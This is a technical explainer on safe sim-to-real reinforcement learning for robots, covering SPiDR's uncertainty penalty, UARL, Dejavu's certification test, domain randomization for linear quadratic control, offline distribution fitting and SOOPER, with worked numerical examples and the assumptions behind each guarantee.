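F is the worst-case loss (the negative of the return), scaled to lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and G is the amount by which the worst-case peak cost exceeds its limit. When the policy far exceeds the limit, G is larger than F, and training reduces G. Once the policy is within the limit, G is zero or negative, so training improves the worst-case return.

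If β is at least 1/((1 − γ)ε), the solution exceeds the limit by at most ε. For the best policy that keeps the limit, the larger of F/β and G is F/β, which is at most ε. The solution minimizes the larger of the two, so neither its F/β nor its G can exceed the best safe policy's F/β. Its G is therefore at most ε, and its worst-case loss is no higher than that policy's. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, β has to be at least 1,000.

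The guarantee applies to an exact solution of this problem, but neural networks find only approximate ones. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that the method stayed within its safety limits and still achieved good returns when they perturbed the simulated dynamics.

### SPiDR's bound on the real cost

As and colleagues wanted a safety margin that works with ordinary domain randomization. Their method's name, SPiDR, stands for sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization. It starts from a bound on the real cost:

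$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[W_\xi(s,a)\big]$$

W_ξ(s, a) is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the next-state distributions of simulator ξ and the real system, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The inner average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. The bound multiplies this average error by L, the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states.

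In the three-state counterexample, the two final states are one unit apart and their future costs differ by 10, so L is 10. The simulators misplace a probability of 0.01 on only one step, and the bound allows 0.09 of extra cost, exactly the difference between 4.59 and 4.68. For a robot that makes small errors at every step, the margin grows quickly. At γ = 0.99 and L = 10 per meter, an average error of 1 mm per step allows 0.99 of extra cost.

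The bound also suggests how to train. The program can add the prediction error to the cost of each step, and the policy then learns to avoid places where the simulator is unreliable. But nobody can measure that error without data from the real system. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement between simulators:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),\qquad v(s,a)=\sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

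Here n simulators with different parameters each compute a next state from the same state and action. The program calculates the variance of each coordinate j across the simulators and sums these variances. Suppose four simulators predict a tilt of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 radians. The variance is 0.01, and multiplying it by λ = 50 adds a penalty of 0.5 to the step, half as much as a violation with a penalty of 1.

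Training follows the usual domain randomization loop with one addition:

1. The program draws many simulators, as usual, and for each of them a further n sets of parameters.
2. The policy acts in its simulator, which returns a reward, a cost and a next state.
3. The n extra simulators take the same action from the same state, and the program computes v from their next states.
4. It stores c + λv in place of the cost. The run continues from the main simulator's next state.
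5. Any algorithm for constrained MDPs then maximizes the average return while keeping the average of the stored costs within the budget.

The limit still applies to an average, but the average now includes a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty applies even when a Fast robot brakes hard in a normal simulator, because the icy simulators among the extra n predict that it would slide much further. To cover the case where the real floor is icy, the penalties would have to add at least 0.45 to Fast's average cost of 0.05.

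### What the SPiDR theorem assumes

As et al. prove that a policy trained this way stays within the budget on the real system if the penalty at every state and action is at least as large as the error term in the bound. The proof also assumes that some policy satisfies the penalized limit and that the future cost changes smoothly with the state, at a rate of at most L. When a robot is beside a staircase, a few centimeters decide whether it falls, so L can be very large.

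A second theorem connects the penalty to the simulators. With high probability, the largest prediction error is at most

$$k_1\,v(s,a)+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{k_3}{n}+k_4\,\varepsilon$$

Here k₁ to k₄ are constants. The two middle terms shrink as n grows, but the ε term doesn't, because ε limits the relative entropy between the real system and the mixture of all the simulators. So the theorem assumes that the simulators are roughly right. It also assumes that their next states always have some minimum spread, which rules out simulators that agree perfectly. The constants grow without limit as the number of states increases, so the theorem gives no usable number for a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

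As and colleagues recommend tuning λ in practice by starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost of a violation. The engineer deploys the resulting policy on the real machine, then lowers λ step by step until the measured cost is close to the budget. They describe the first deployment as safe if the starting value is high enough, but choosing that value depends on the engineer's knowledge of the simulator, and each lower value has to be tested on the real machine.

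The right value also varies a lot between tasks. It was 45 for a model race car and 0.6 for a simulated cart-pole. This is partly because v adds variances in different units, so recording a position in millimeters instead of meters would make its contribution to v a million times larger.

### SPiDR on two robots and in simulation

The real race car had to drive to a goal past three obstacles. Its cost was the kinetic energy at each collision, plus a penalty for leaving the arena. The Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow speed commands, and it incurred a cost of 1 at every step when any joint was outside the middle part of its range. As and colleagues trained all policies in simulation and ran five trials on the car and ten on the Go1.

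SPiDR stayed within the safety limit on both real machines, the car and the Go1. Domain randomization stayed within it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines. On the car, domain randomization also earned a lower return than SPiDR because it often overshot the goal, while SPiDR drove more slowly and did not. On the Go1, both methods' returns fell by about the same amount from simulation to reality. When As and colleagues repeated the Go1 test with PPO instead of SAC, again only SPiDR stayed within the limit.

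They also tried RAMU on the Go1. It followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. RAMU ran at its default settings and trained on a single simulator without randomization, which As and colleagues think is the main reason for the falls. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which kind of pessimism is better. They suggest combining the two methods.

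These are small samples for a safety claim. If a policy had a 20% chance of a bad collision in each run, about a third of five-run tests would show no bad collisions. The strongest evidence is the contrast with domain randomization on the same machines.

Lowering the budget during training would be a simpler way to get a margin. On the real car, As and colleagues tried budgets of 7.5 and 0, which reduced the real cost, but not enough. At a budget of 0, the training algorithm couldn't find a policy that met the limit even in simulation. A lower budget also adds the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR's penalty is highest where small changes matter most. For a simulated pole on a cart, the penalty peaks when the pole is nearly upright and grows with the force applied.

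Six simulated tasks tested SPiDR under more controlled conditions: a cart-pole, three walking robots, a navigation task and a simulated version of the race car. Most of the tests varied parameters that training had held fixed, such as torso length or damping. SPiDR stayed within the safety limit on all six tasks, while domain randomization and training on the nominal model did not. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the cart-pole and the walking robots.

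Domain randomization was unlikely to keep the safety limit in a test like this, because Queeney and Benosman had already found that randomizing the wrong parameter barely improved safety. So As and colleagues also widened the range of a parameter that does matter, the simulated car's throttle, from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9. Policies trained with domain randomization still exceeded the limit at every width.

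On three of the walking robots, eight extra simulators were enough to stay within the safety limit, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly. With a single extra simulator, the variance is always zero, so the method reduces to ordinary domain randomization.

### When all the simulators agree and are wrong

The bound depends on how much the simulators differ from reality, but the variance only measures how much they differ from each other. If none of them models the drop in voltage as the battery drains, they can all predict the same strong push from a motor that is actually weak. The variance is then zero, and so is the penalty.

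The simulators in the counterexample are identical, so any variance in the next state comes from chance. That variance is 0.25 for the cautious action and very slightly less for the risky one. Because the penalty is almost the same for both, it doesn't discourage the risky action in particular and works only as a uniform margin. At λ = 0.36 the policy always takes the cautious action. At lower values it sometimes takes the risky one and breaks the real limit, and at higher values no policy satisfies the penalized limit. The range of workable values is this narrow because the example sets the budget at exactly the lowest level any policy can meet.

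The simulated race car provides evidence to the contrary. Its training model left out the forces between tires and ground, while the test model included them along with detailed motor dynamics. No throttle or steering parameter could reproduce that difference, yet SPiDR stayed within the safety limit, the only method to do so.

This is probably because the two kinds of error occur in the same situations. Tires slip when the car turns hard at high speed, which is also when a small change in a throttle parameter changes the next state the most. The policy drove more slowly to avoid disagreement between the simulators, and so it also avoided slipping. Fast, forceful motion probably produces both kinds of error on many machines. But the penalty would not keep a slow-moving robot away from a hook that can catch its cable, because the simulators agree almost perfectly at low speed.

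One other team has also tested SPiDR. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) compared it with their own method on three simulated tasks in which the training simulator was deliberately too optimistic. SPiDR stayed safe on all three, but they had chosen λ for each task by trying several values in the test environments and preferring those that broke the limit least often. On one task, the recommended starting rule gave λ = 120, at which no policy could satisfy the penalized limit, so they had to lower λ to 5.

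### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

The remaining methods check a finished policy before it runs on the real machine. A shield is another option, a program that overrides dangerous actions while the policy runs. Tangri and Calliess cite work by Hsu and colleagues (2023) that combines a learned shield with a second, more accurate simulator used between training and deployment.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) presents UARL, a method that checks whether real conditions resemble those in training. UARL trains several critics together with the policy. Each critic learns to predict returns as usual on data from the current simulators. On data from more widely randomized simulators, an extra term in the training objective pushes each critic's predictions away from their usual targets.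 The critics' predictions then agree on familiar data and disagree on unfamiliar data.

The procedure needs a few recordings from the real machine, which a safe default controller can supply:

1. The program computes the critics' predictions for the recorded states and actions and measures the variance between critics.
2. It compares this variance with a threshold set from 100 runs in familiar conditions.
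3. If the variance is below the threshold, the engineer may deploy the policy.
4. Otherwise the program adds the wider simulators to the training set, retrains, creates a still wider set for the critics to disagree on, and returns to step 1.

This also gives a rule for when to stop widening the randomization range. Danesh and colleagues tested it on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, using ten recorded runs. A policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the base walked stably in simulation, but the critics disagreed too much on the real recordings. After retraining with up to 3 kg, the policy passed the check and then completed 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and a smooth resin floor, including with a 3 kg payload. The standard range in their simulator goes up to 5 kg, so the check avoided some unnecessary widening.

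These trials show that an approved policy worked, but not that the rejected one would have failed. Simulated experiments provide some evidence on that point. On a four-legged robot with varying mass, lower disagreement was associated with higher returns in the target environment, and UARL separated familiar from unfamiliar masses more consistently than four other methods that use several critics.

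Passing the check doesn't establish that the robot keeps a safety limit, since UARL doesn't estimate any cost. The critics take only states and actions as input, not what each action leads to. A heavy payload is therefore detectable if it makes the robot move through unusual positions, but if the recorded positions and commands look ordinary, the critics can agree even though the robot responds differently. The recordings come from the default controller, and the new policy may take the robot into other states. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on representative recordings and randomizes only one parameter at a time.

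### Certifying a candidate from recorded data

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, applies when a safe policy already controls the real system and engineers want to replace it with a candidate trained in simulation. Dejavu estimates the candidate's real cost using only recordings of the current policy, so the candidate doesn't control the real system until its estimated cost is within the safety limit.

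This is possible if the current policy chooses its actions partly at random. Suppose it goes fast 20% of the time and the candidate would go fast 40% of the time. Each recorded fast action then counts double. If going fast causes a collision one time in ten, the recordings contain 0.02 collisions per decision, and doubling them gives the candidate's true rate, 0.04. Over several steps, the program multiplies the ratios:

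$$\rho_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{candidate}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{current}}(a_i\mid s_i)},\qquad X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\min(\rho_t,\rho_{\max})\,c_t$$

X is the reweighted cost of one recorded run of H steps. Without a cap, a single run could dominate the estimate, since a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiplies to almost 14,000. The experiments cap the product of the ratios at about 2.7. They also penalize candidate policies during training for moving far from the current policy, which keeps the ratios near 1 but makes each improvement small.

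The next question is how many recorded runs are enough. Dejavu answers it with an imaginary gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the average cost is below the limit. After each run, the capital changes to

$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+b_n(m-Y_n)\big)$$

Y_n is X divided by its largest possible value, m is the cost limit on the same scale, and b_n is the size of the bet, fixed before the run. The capital grows after a run whose cost is below the limit and shrinks after one whose cost is above it. The candidate passes when the capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05. If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, the game is fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the candidate ever passes is at most α.

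Repeating an ordinary statistical test until it passes makes false approvals more likely, but this test allows a check after every new run. Tangri and Calliess also allow for an unlimited series of candidates. They divide a total error probability among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. When a test approves its candidate, its share carries over to the next test. In their experiments, the chance that any policy ever deployed would break the limit was at most 10%, including the chance that the first one was already unsafe.

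A bad simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the simulator plays no part in the test. It only produces worse candidates, which are more likely to fail. The guarantee does depend on several other conditions:

- Costs have a known upper limit.
- The cap on the weights never takes effect.
- Nobody trains or selects the candidate using the recordings that will test it.
- The first policy is safe.
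- The recorded runs are independent, and the system doesn't change over time.

### The amount of data and the cap on the weights

The expected number of runs before a candidate passes is at least roughly

$$2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\;\max\Big\{\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2},\;\frac{w-\ell}{s}\Big\}$$

where ℓ is the cost limit, s is how far the candidate's expected cost is below it, σ² is the variance of X and w is its largest possible value. Safer candidates are therefore cheaper to certify, and one that only just meets the limit may take more data than anyone can collect.

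Even excellent candidates need many runs to pass. In one task, which uses a simulated running robot, the cost limit is 5, w is about 272, and the first test has an α of 0.019. A candidate that incurs no cost would still need about 425 runs of 1,000 steps each, and one that incurs half the permitted cost would need at least 850. Tangri and Calliess stopped each test after 1,024 new runs.

All three tasks used an optimistic simulator for training and a second simulator in place of the real system. In the first task, a robot had to run fast without exceeding 3.21 m/s. In the second, a point-shaped robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and the second simulator applied each command one step late, a delay the training simulator didn't include. The third task was a small grid representing a frozen lake. Each method had 20 training runs per task.

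Dejavu kept within its permitted failure rate on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR. HCPI, an older certification method, was also safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. CPO, a standard safe-training algorithm that learned directly in the stand-in system, earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that broke the limit. But twenty runs are a weak test of a 10% failure rate, because a method that really failed 20% of the time would still fail two times or fewer in about one in five such experiments.

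Dejavu used far more data from the stand-in system than SPiDR, which used such data only in trials to choose λ. At 50 decisions per second, Dejavu's 9.57 million steps for the running robot would take about 53 hours on a real machine.

The cap on the weights did take effect in these experiments. If it never did, the average capped weight would be exactly 1. Whenever it does, it removes some of the candidate's cost from the estimate, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess derive an upper limit on this error. The last column below applies it to their reported averages, assuming that every step loses the same share of the weight:

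| Task | Cost limit | Average capped weight | Steps of real-side data | Largest possible underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 5 | 0.80 | 9.57 million | 20 |
| Navigation | 8 | 0.92 | 8.65 million | 8 |
| Frozen lake | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.80 million | 1.3 |

On the running robot, the possible error is four times the cost limit, so the formal guarantee doesn't hold there. The actual error was probably much smaller, because the calculation assumes that all the lost weight falls on steps with the maximum cost, and the early steps, which count most, probably lose less than the average. If the lost weight had only typical costs, the estimated cost of a candidate at the limit would be about 1 point too low. Separate test runs confirmed that the deployed policies were safe at the required rate, but this is an experimental result for three tasks, not the theorem's formal guarantee.

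The test also certifies safety only on average across the recordings. A company that pools recordings from nine normal buildings and one icy building would estimate that Fast falls 0.05 times per run and approve it under a limit of 0.1. To protect the customer with the icy floor, the company would need enough recordings from that building to test Fast on those alone.

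## How does data from the real system change the choice?

An engineer can use recordings from the real machine to test a finished policy, to narrow the range of plausible parameters before training, or to let the policy keep learning once it is running. With enough data, the best guess may become so accurate that the benefits of averaging over plausible parameters or planning for the worst case no longer outweigh the drawbacks. The amount of data required is easiest to work out for linear systems.

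### The linear quadratic regulator

The linear quadratic regulator is a standard problem in control theory. The next state depends linearly on the current state and the command, and the cost is quadratic in both:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad \text{cost per step}=x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$$

Here x is the state, u the command and w Gaussian noise. The matrices A and B determine how the system responds, while Q and R set the penalties for states far from zero and for large commands. Lee's docking robot has this form. If A and B are known, the best controller is u = Kx, where K is a fixed matrix that a short calculation gives exactly.

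Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study what happens when A and B are unknown. The engineer first runs N experiments with random commands and fits the d unknown entries of A and B, written θ, by least squares. The result is an estimate θ̂ and a confidence ellipsoid G around it. Let C(K, θ) be the long-run average cost per step of controller K on system θ. They compare three designs:

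- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exactly right and minimizes C(K, θ̂).
- Domain randomization minimizes the average of C(K, θ) over systems drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid.
- Robust control minimizes the worst case over the ellipsoid, but of the regret and not of the cost itself:

$$\min_K\;\max_{\theta\in G}\big[C(K,\theta)-C(K(\theta),\theta)\big]$$

K(θ) is the best controller for system θ, so the regret is the extra cost of not knowing θ. Fujinami and colleagues chose regret, which they note is nonstandard, because it simplifies the analysis. The worst-case methods described earlier use the return itself, which corresponds to the cost here.

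### An example with one unknown number

Their paper includes a case small enough to work by hand. The state is a single number, and only its growth factor a is unknown:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t+w_t$$

The true value is a = 1.05, so deviations grow by 5% per step if nobody intervenes. With Q = 1 and R = 1000, commands are expensive and a good controller pushes no harder than necessary. The controller u = kx multiplies the deviation by a + k at each step. If the noise has variance 1, the average cost is

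$$C(k,a)=\frac{1+1000k^2}{1-(a+k)^2}\quad\text{when }|a+k|<1,$$

and otherwise the cost is infinite, because the state never settles. For a = 1.05 the best choice is k = −0.106, with a cost of about 112.

If the experiments give an estimate of 1.01, certainty equivalence selects k = −0.0424. This controller would shrink deviations by about 3% per step on the estimated system, but on the real one they grow by 0.76% per step and double roughly every 90 steps. An error of the same size in the other direction does much less harm. An estimate of 1.09 leads to a controller whose cost on the real system is about 136, only 21% above the optimum.

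A cautious designer would allow for a range of values. The simplest precaution is to design for the largest a in the range, since that system is the hardest to stabilize. The table gives the cost of this controller and three others on the real system, for a narrow and a wide range:

| Design | Cost if a may lie between 0.95 and 1.15 | Cost if a may lie between 0.3 and 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, uniform draws | 145 | 796 |
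| Lowest worst-case regret | 149 | 871 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 197 | 1,104 |
| Best controller for the largest a | 197 | 1,611 |

All four stabilize the real system, which certainty equivalence did not. But with the wide range, their cost is between seven and fourteen times the optimum. More data narrows the range, which reduces the extra cost caused by caution.

Minimizing regret gives a smaller k than minimizing worst-case cost because some systems have a high cost under any controller. At a = 1.15, even the best controller has a cost of 327, so when the range is narrow, the worst-case-cost design depends entirely on that system. Regret subtracts the unavoidable 327, so the excess cost of overly strong commands at a = 0.95 also affects the design and lowers k.

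Domain randomization has the lowest cost in both columns, and it is safer here than in the robot benchmarks. In those benchmarks, a robot that fell lost only the points left in the episode, so a high average could hide failures on a few systems. In the linear problem, the average cost is infinite if the controller fails to stabilize a set of systems that has any positive probability. Minimizing the average therefore comes close to requiring stability in the worst case.

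### How quickly each design improves

With more experiments, all three designs approach the optimal cost. Fujinami and colleagues prove upper bounds on the remaining excess cost. Leaving out constant factors and terms that shrink faster, these are

$$\text{certainty equivalence, domain randomization: }\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\,\mathrm{FI}^{-1})}{N}\qquad\text{robust control: }\frac{d\,\|H\,\mathrm{FI}^{-1}\|}{N}$$

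The matrix H measures how sharply the real cost rises when the controller is tuned to slightly wrong parameters. FI is the Fisher information, which measures how much one experiment reveals about each parameter. For large N, the estimation errors have a covariance of about FI⁻¹/N, so the product H FI⁻¹ combines the likely size of each error with how much it raises the cost. The trace, tr, adds up the contributions from all directions of error. The norm ‖·‖ is roughly the largest contribution, and robust control's bound multiplies it by d, as if every direction contributed that much.

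Suppose there are 100 parameters, H FI⁻¹ is diagonal, and one parameter contributes 10 while the other 99 contribute 0.1 each. The trace is 19.9 and d times the norm is 1,000, about 50 times as much. If all the contributions were equal, the two bounds would be the same. Robust control therefore looks worst when only a few parameters matter, as is probably common in machines with many parts.

Wagenmaker and colleagues (2021) showed that no method can improve on the rate tr(H FI⁻¹)/N as N grows. Certainty equivalence and domain randomization both achieve this rate, up to a constant. In the bound that Fujinami and colleagues prove, the constant for domain randomization is about 40, of which 8 comes from estimation error and 32 from deliberately spreading the simulators over the ellipsoid. Setting the spread to zero would eliminate the 32, but it would also reduce the method to certainty equivalence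 and remove any protection when data is scarce. Fujinami and colleagues chose the ellipsoid because its spread shrinks just fast enough to preserve the rate.

For robust control, the new bound improves on the previous one, in which the excess cost fell only as 1/√N. Cutting the excess tenfold takes 10 times as much data under the new bound, compared with 100 times under the old one. The paper conjectures that robust control is slower than the other two designs, but an upper bound can't prove this without a matching lower bound.

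### How much data is enough to start

The bounds hold only once N passes a threshold, which the paper calls the burn-in time. This threshold depends on ‖P‖, a measure of the optimal cost, which is about 112 in the example with one unknown number. The proven threshold grows as ‖P‖¹⁰ for certainty equivalence and as the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² for robust control. Here r is a distance such that any set of parameters within r of the true ones must have a member whose optimal controller stabilizes all the others. In the example, r is 0.75, so 1/r² is less than 2 and ‖P‖⁴ is the larger term.

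The fourth power of 112 is already about 160 million, and the tenth is about 3 × 10²⁰. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, so they aren't estimates of how many samples are needed. They do support the idea that robust control can start working earlier than certainty equivalence, which is consistent with the example.

The theoretical results are much less favorable to domain randomization. Its proven threshold grows as ‖P‖¹¹, faster than the one for certainty equivalence, and the proof requires the drawn systems to lie within 1/(256‖P‖⁵) of one another. In the example, this limits a to a range of about 2 × 10⁻¹³, which is practically a single point. Fujinami and colleagues couldn't rule out that, with a wider distribution, the controller performs very badly near the true system but well elsewhere. They still conjecture that domain randomization needs less data than certainty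 equivalence and more than robust control.

Their first experiment supports this. It uses a system with three states, three commands and 18 unknown entries that drifts away from zero without control. Over 500 random seeds, domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually as fast as certainty equivalence. The second experiment used a nonlinear pendulum and 100 seeds. The controllers repeatedly planned a short way ahead, using either the estimated model or an average over several sampled models. Averaging performed better when data was scarce, and the two improved at the same rate when data was plentiful. The pendulum test didn't include robust control, which is much harder to compute for nonlinear systems.

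The theorem's confidence ellipsoid is also far wider than 95% confidence requires. With one parameter, its half-width is about 8.7 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% confidence interval. Shrinking it to the ordinary width takes around 20 times as much data. A worst-case design that uses the theorem's formula will therefore be too cautious and lose performance.

### Drawing new systems at every step

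To solve the averaged problem, Fujinami and colleagues draw a set of systems once, start from the certainty-equivalent controller and improve it by gradient descent on that set. When the current controller doesn't stabilize one of the systems, the cost for that system is infinite and has no usable gradient, so the program skips it until the controller can stabilize it. They have no proof that this method converges, though it did in their experiments.

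Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, draw new systems at every gradient step instead. They prove that with a suitable step size and enough systems per step, the controller's average cost gets within any chosen distance of the lowest possible, with high probability. The proof requires a starting controller that already stabilizes every system in the range, and the range has to be extremely narrow. For the example with one unknown number, their condition allows a to vary by only about 10⁻¹⁷. They call such conditions very restrictive and say that loosening them is the main task for future work.

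Their experiment is more informative about practical ranges. The task is to balance a linearized cart-pole whose pole length is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 m. One version of the training drew 8 lengths at the start and kept them for all 10,000 gradient steps, while the other drew 8 new lengths at each step. Over 1,000 trials, the second version produced controllers with a lower average cost, and the cost varied less from trial to trial. It took 40.5 seconds per controller, compared with 33.1 for the first version.

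This is expected, because a fixed set of 8 draws misses the shortest tenth of the range 43% of the time. A larger fixed set would narrow the gap. Ordinary domain randomization already improves on a fixed set by making a new draw for each episode.

### Fitting the distribution to recordings

Robot simulators are rarely linear, so engineers can't simply take a confidence ellipsoid from a least-squares fit. They can still use recordings from the real robot to choose the randomization distribution, instead of setting ranges by hand or widening them as the policy succeeds. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) calls this offline domain randomization because it needs no further trials on the real machine.

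BayesSim, which Ramos, Possas and Fox introduced in 2019, trains a neural network on simulated runs to predict which parameters produced them. Given a recording from the real machine, the network outputs a probability distribution over the parameters, and training then draws its simulators from that distribution. DROPO (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2023) fits a Gaussian distribution over the parameters directly. It looks for the mean μ and covariance Σ that make the recorded transitions most likely:

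$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[P_\xi(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\big]$$

N is now the number of recorded transitions. The search doesn't need a differentiable simulator, so it works with ordinary simulation software. According to Fickinger and colleagues, DROPO transferred better than BayesSim and uniform randomization on standard benchmarks.

Suppose a command to the docking robot changes its velocity by ξ plus noise, where ξ is the motor strength, and the recorded changes average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the simulator's noise also has a standard deviation of 0.10, it explains all of the variation, and the formula's best fit for ξ is a mean of 0.8 with no spread. If the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.06, the best fit gives ξ a standard deviation of 0.08 to account for the rest. An effect missing from the simulator,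 such as falling battery voltage, can therefore show up as spread in a parameter. This might help, since the policy then also trains on weaker motors.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that as data accumulates, the fitted distribution shrinks to a single point at the true parameters. This would tighten the bound by Chen and colleagues, in which one factor of M comes from averaging over M equally likely simulators. That factor is 1,000 with 1,000 simulators, but it falls to 2 once the fit puts half the probability on the real system.

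### Where the fit goes wrong

The theorem describes the limit of unlimited data and gives no sample size that is large enough in practice. With little data, the formula can badly understate the uncertainty. Suppose the docking robot makes only four recordings and the simulator models the noise correctly. The estimated motor strength then has a standard error of 0.05, but the fitted spread is exactly zero about three times in four. In those cases, the policy would train on one wrong motor strength as if it were certain, which is certainty equivalence.

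The likelihood formula averages over ξ separately for each transition, as though the motor strength changed at every step. The fitted spread therefore measures variation between transitions, not how uncertain the engineer should be about a fixed value. BayesSim aims to estimate that uncertainty, and a confidence ellipsoid also widens when data is scarce. Someone who uses the likelihood formula on a few recordings should probably set a minimum spread.

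The theorem has several other conditions, and each corresponds to a way the fit can fail in practice.

**The recordings must be enough to determine the parameters.** A robot with a 10 N motor and a mass of 2 kg accelerates at 5 m/s², and so does one with a 20 N motor and a mass of 4 kg. The engineer can't tell them apart from recordings of unloaded driving. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fit then approaches the set of distributions that explain the data equally well, but it may end up anywhere in that set. A wrong fit goes unnoticed until the robot picks up a load. With 2 kg added, the first robot accelerates at 2.5 m/s² and the second at 3.3 m/s². More recordings of unloaded driving don't help, so the engineer has to record the robot carrying something or keep the randomization wide across the combinations of force and mass that fit the data.

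**The system must stay the same while it is recorded.** The basic proof assumes independent transitions. A relaxed version allows dependent transitions if their statistics don't change over time, which excludes a log recorded while the battery drains from full to empty.

**The candidate distributions must allow for the recorded transitions.** If some candidates assign a recorded transition almost zero probability, the logarithm of that probability is hugely negative, and a few outliers can dominate the fit. The proof requires a limit on how often this happens. It also requires the probabilities to depend smoothly on the parameters, which is a mild requirement. Contacts make a robot's motion change abruptly with its position, but a slightly different friction coefficient usually changes the probabilities only slightly.

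**The simulator must be able to represent the real system.** If it can't, the fit approaches whichever distribution makes the data most likely, which may not be a good one for training. Fickinger and colleagues show that, for runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy loses at most an extra 4H²Δ in return, where Δ is the largest difference between the real and fitted transition probabilities over all states and actions. At H = 1,000 the return can't exceed 1,000, so the bound is informative only if Δ is below 0.00025. For a simulator without noise, the bound is informative only if the predictions are perfect, because two next states even a millimeter apart count as completely different.

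Fitting the simulator's parameters to real data may leave errors that come mostly from mechanisms the simulator omits. A policy trained on a narrow fitted distribution is less likely to tolerate those errors by accident than one trained on a wide distribution.

### Learning after deployment

A policy can also keep learning from the real machine while it works. But learning requires trying unfamiliar actions, some of which may be dangerous. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which starts with a cautious policy that already keeps its expected cost within the budget. That policy could come from pessimistic training in a simulator, and Wendl and colleagues list RAMU and SPiDR among the ways to produce one.

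The certification method described earlier kept a new policy off the machine until its estimated cost was low enough. SOOPER lets the new policy act immediately and takes over when necessary:

1. Before each action, the program adds up the cost of the run so far.
2. It adds a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy.
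3. If the total is below the budget d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy chooses.
4. After the run, the program uses the recording to update a learned model of the machine, then trains the new policy inside that model.

The estimate in step 2 adds a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. In practice the model is a set of neural networks, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 5 and the run has cost 2 so far. An action has a predicted further cost of 2.2 and an uncertainty penalty of 1.2. The total is 5.4, so the cautious policy takes over. Later, when more recordings have cut the penalty to 0.3, the total is 4.5 and the robot may take the action. More behavior is permitted as data comes in, even though the budget stays the same.

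During training inside the model, a simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the new policy receives a low estimate of the return the cautious policy would earn from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover only when it can do better on its own. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect recordings that will reduce the penalties. Because the rule for ending runs includes the safety limit, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy.

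Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy's expected cost stays within the budget from the first episode on. They also bound the total return lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy. The bound grows as √N times the 7/2 power of a quantity that measures how hard the machine's dynamics are to learn. If that quantity grows more slowly than roughly N^(1/7), the loss per episode shrinks toward zero. The proofs assume that the real dynamics are smooth to a known degree and that the model's uncertainty estimate is always large enough to cover its errors. The neural networks in the experiments don't guarantee that coverage, because their predictions, like those of SPiDR's simulators, can agree and still be wrong.

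Unlike simulators with adjustable parameters, models learned from the real machine's data aren't limited to the effects an engineer thought to include. If tires slip in hard turns, the recordings will contain the slip. A draining battery is harder to model, since the same state and command then give different results on different days and the state doesn't include the cause.

In simulation, SOOPER started from policies trained under the wrong dynamics and continued learning under the right ones. On all five tasks, it stayed within the cost budget throughout and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that did so. In another task, it started from a policy trained only on 2 million recorded transitions and again improved without exceeding the budget.

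The hardware test used a small race car, much like the one in the SPiDR experiments, that makes 60 decisions per second and has to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the return of its starting policy while keeping the cost within the budget. No other learning method ran on the car, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from SOOPER's design. It does give an idea of how much return a cautious simulator-trained policy can miss.

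The guarantee also depends on the starting policy, which must satisfy the budget under every model that is plausible before any learning. This is the worst-case safety limit from the previous section. A designer who uses SOOPER must still find such a policy first, but can accept a slow one because it will improve.
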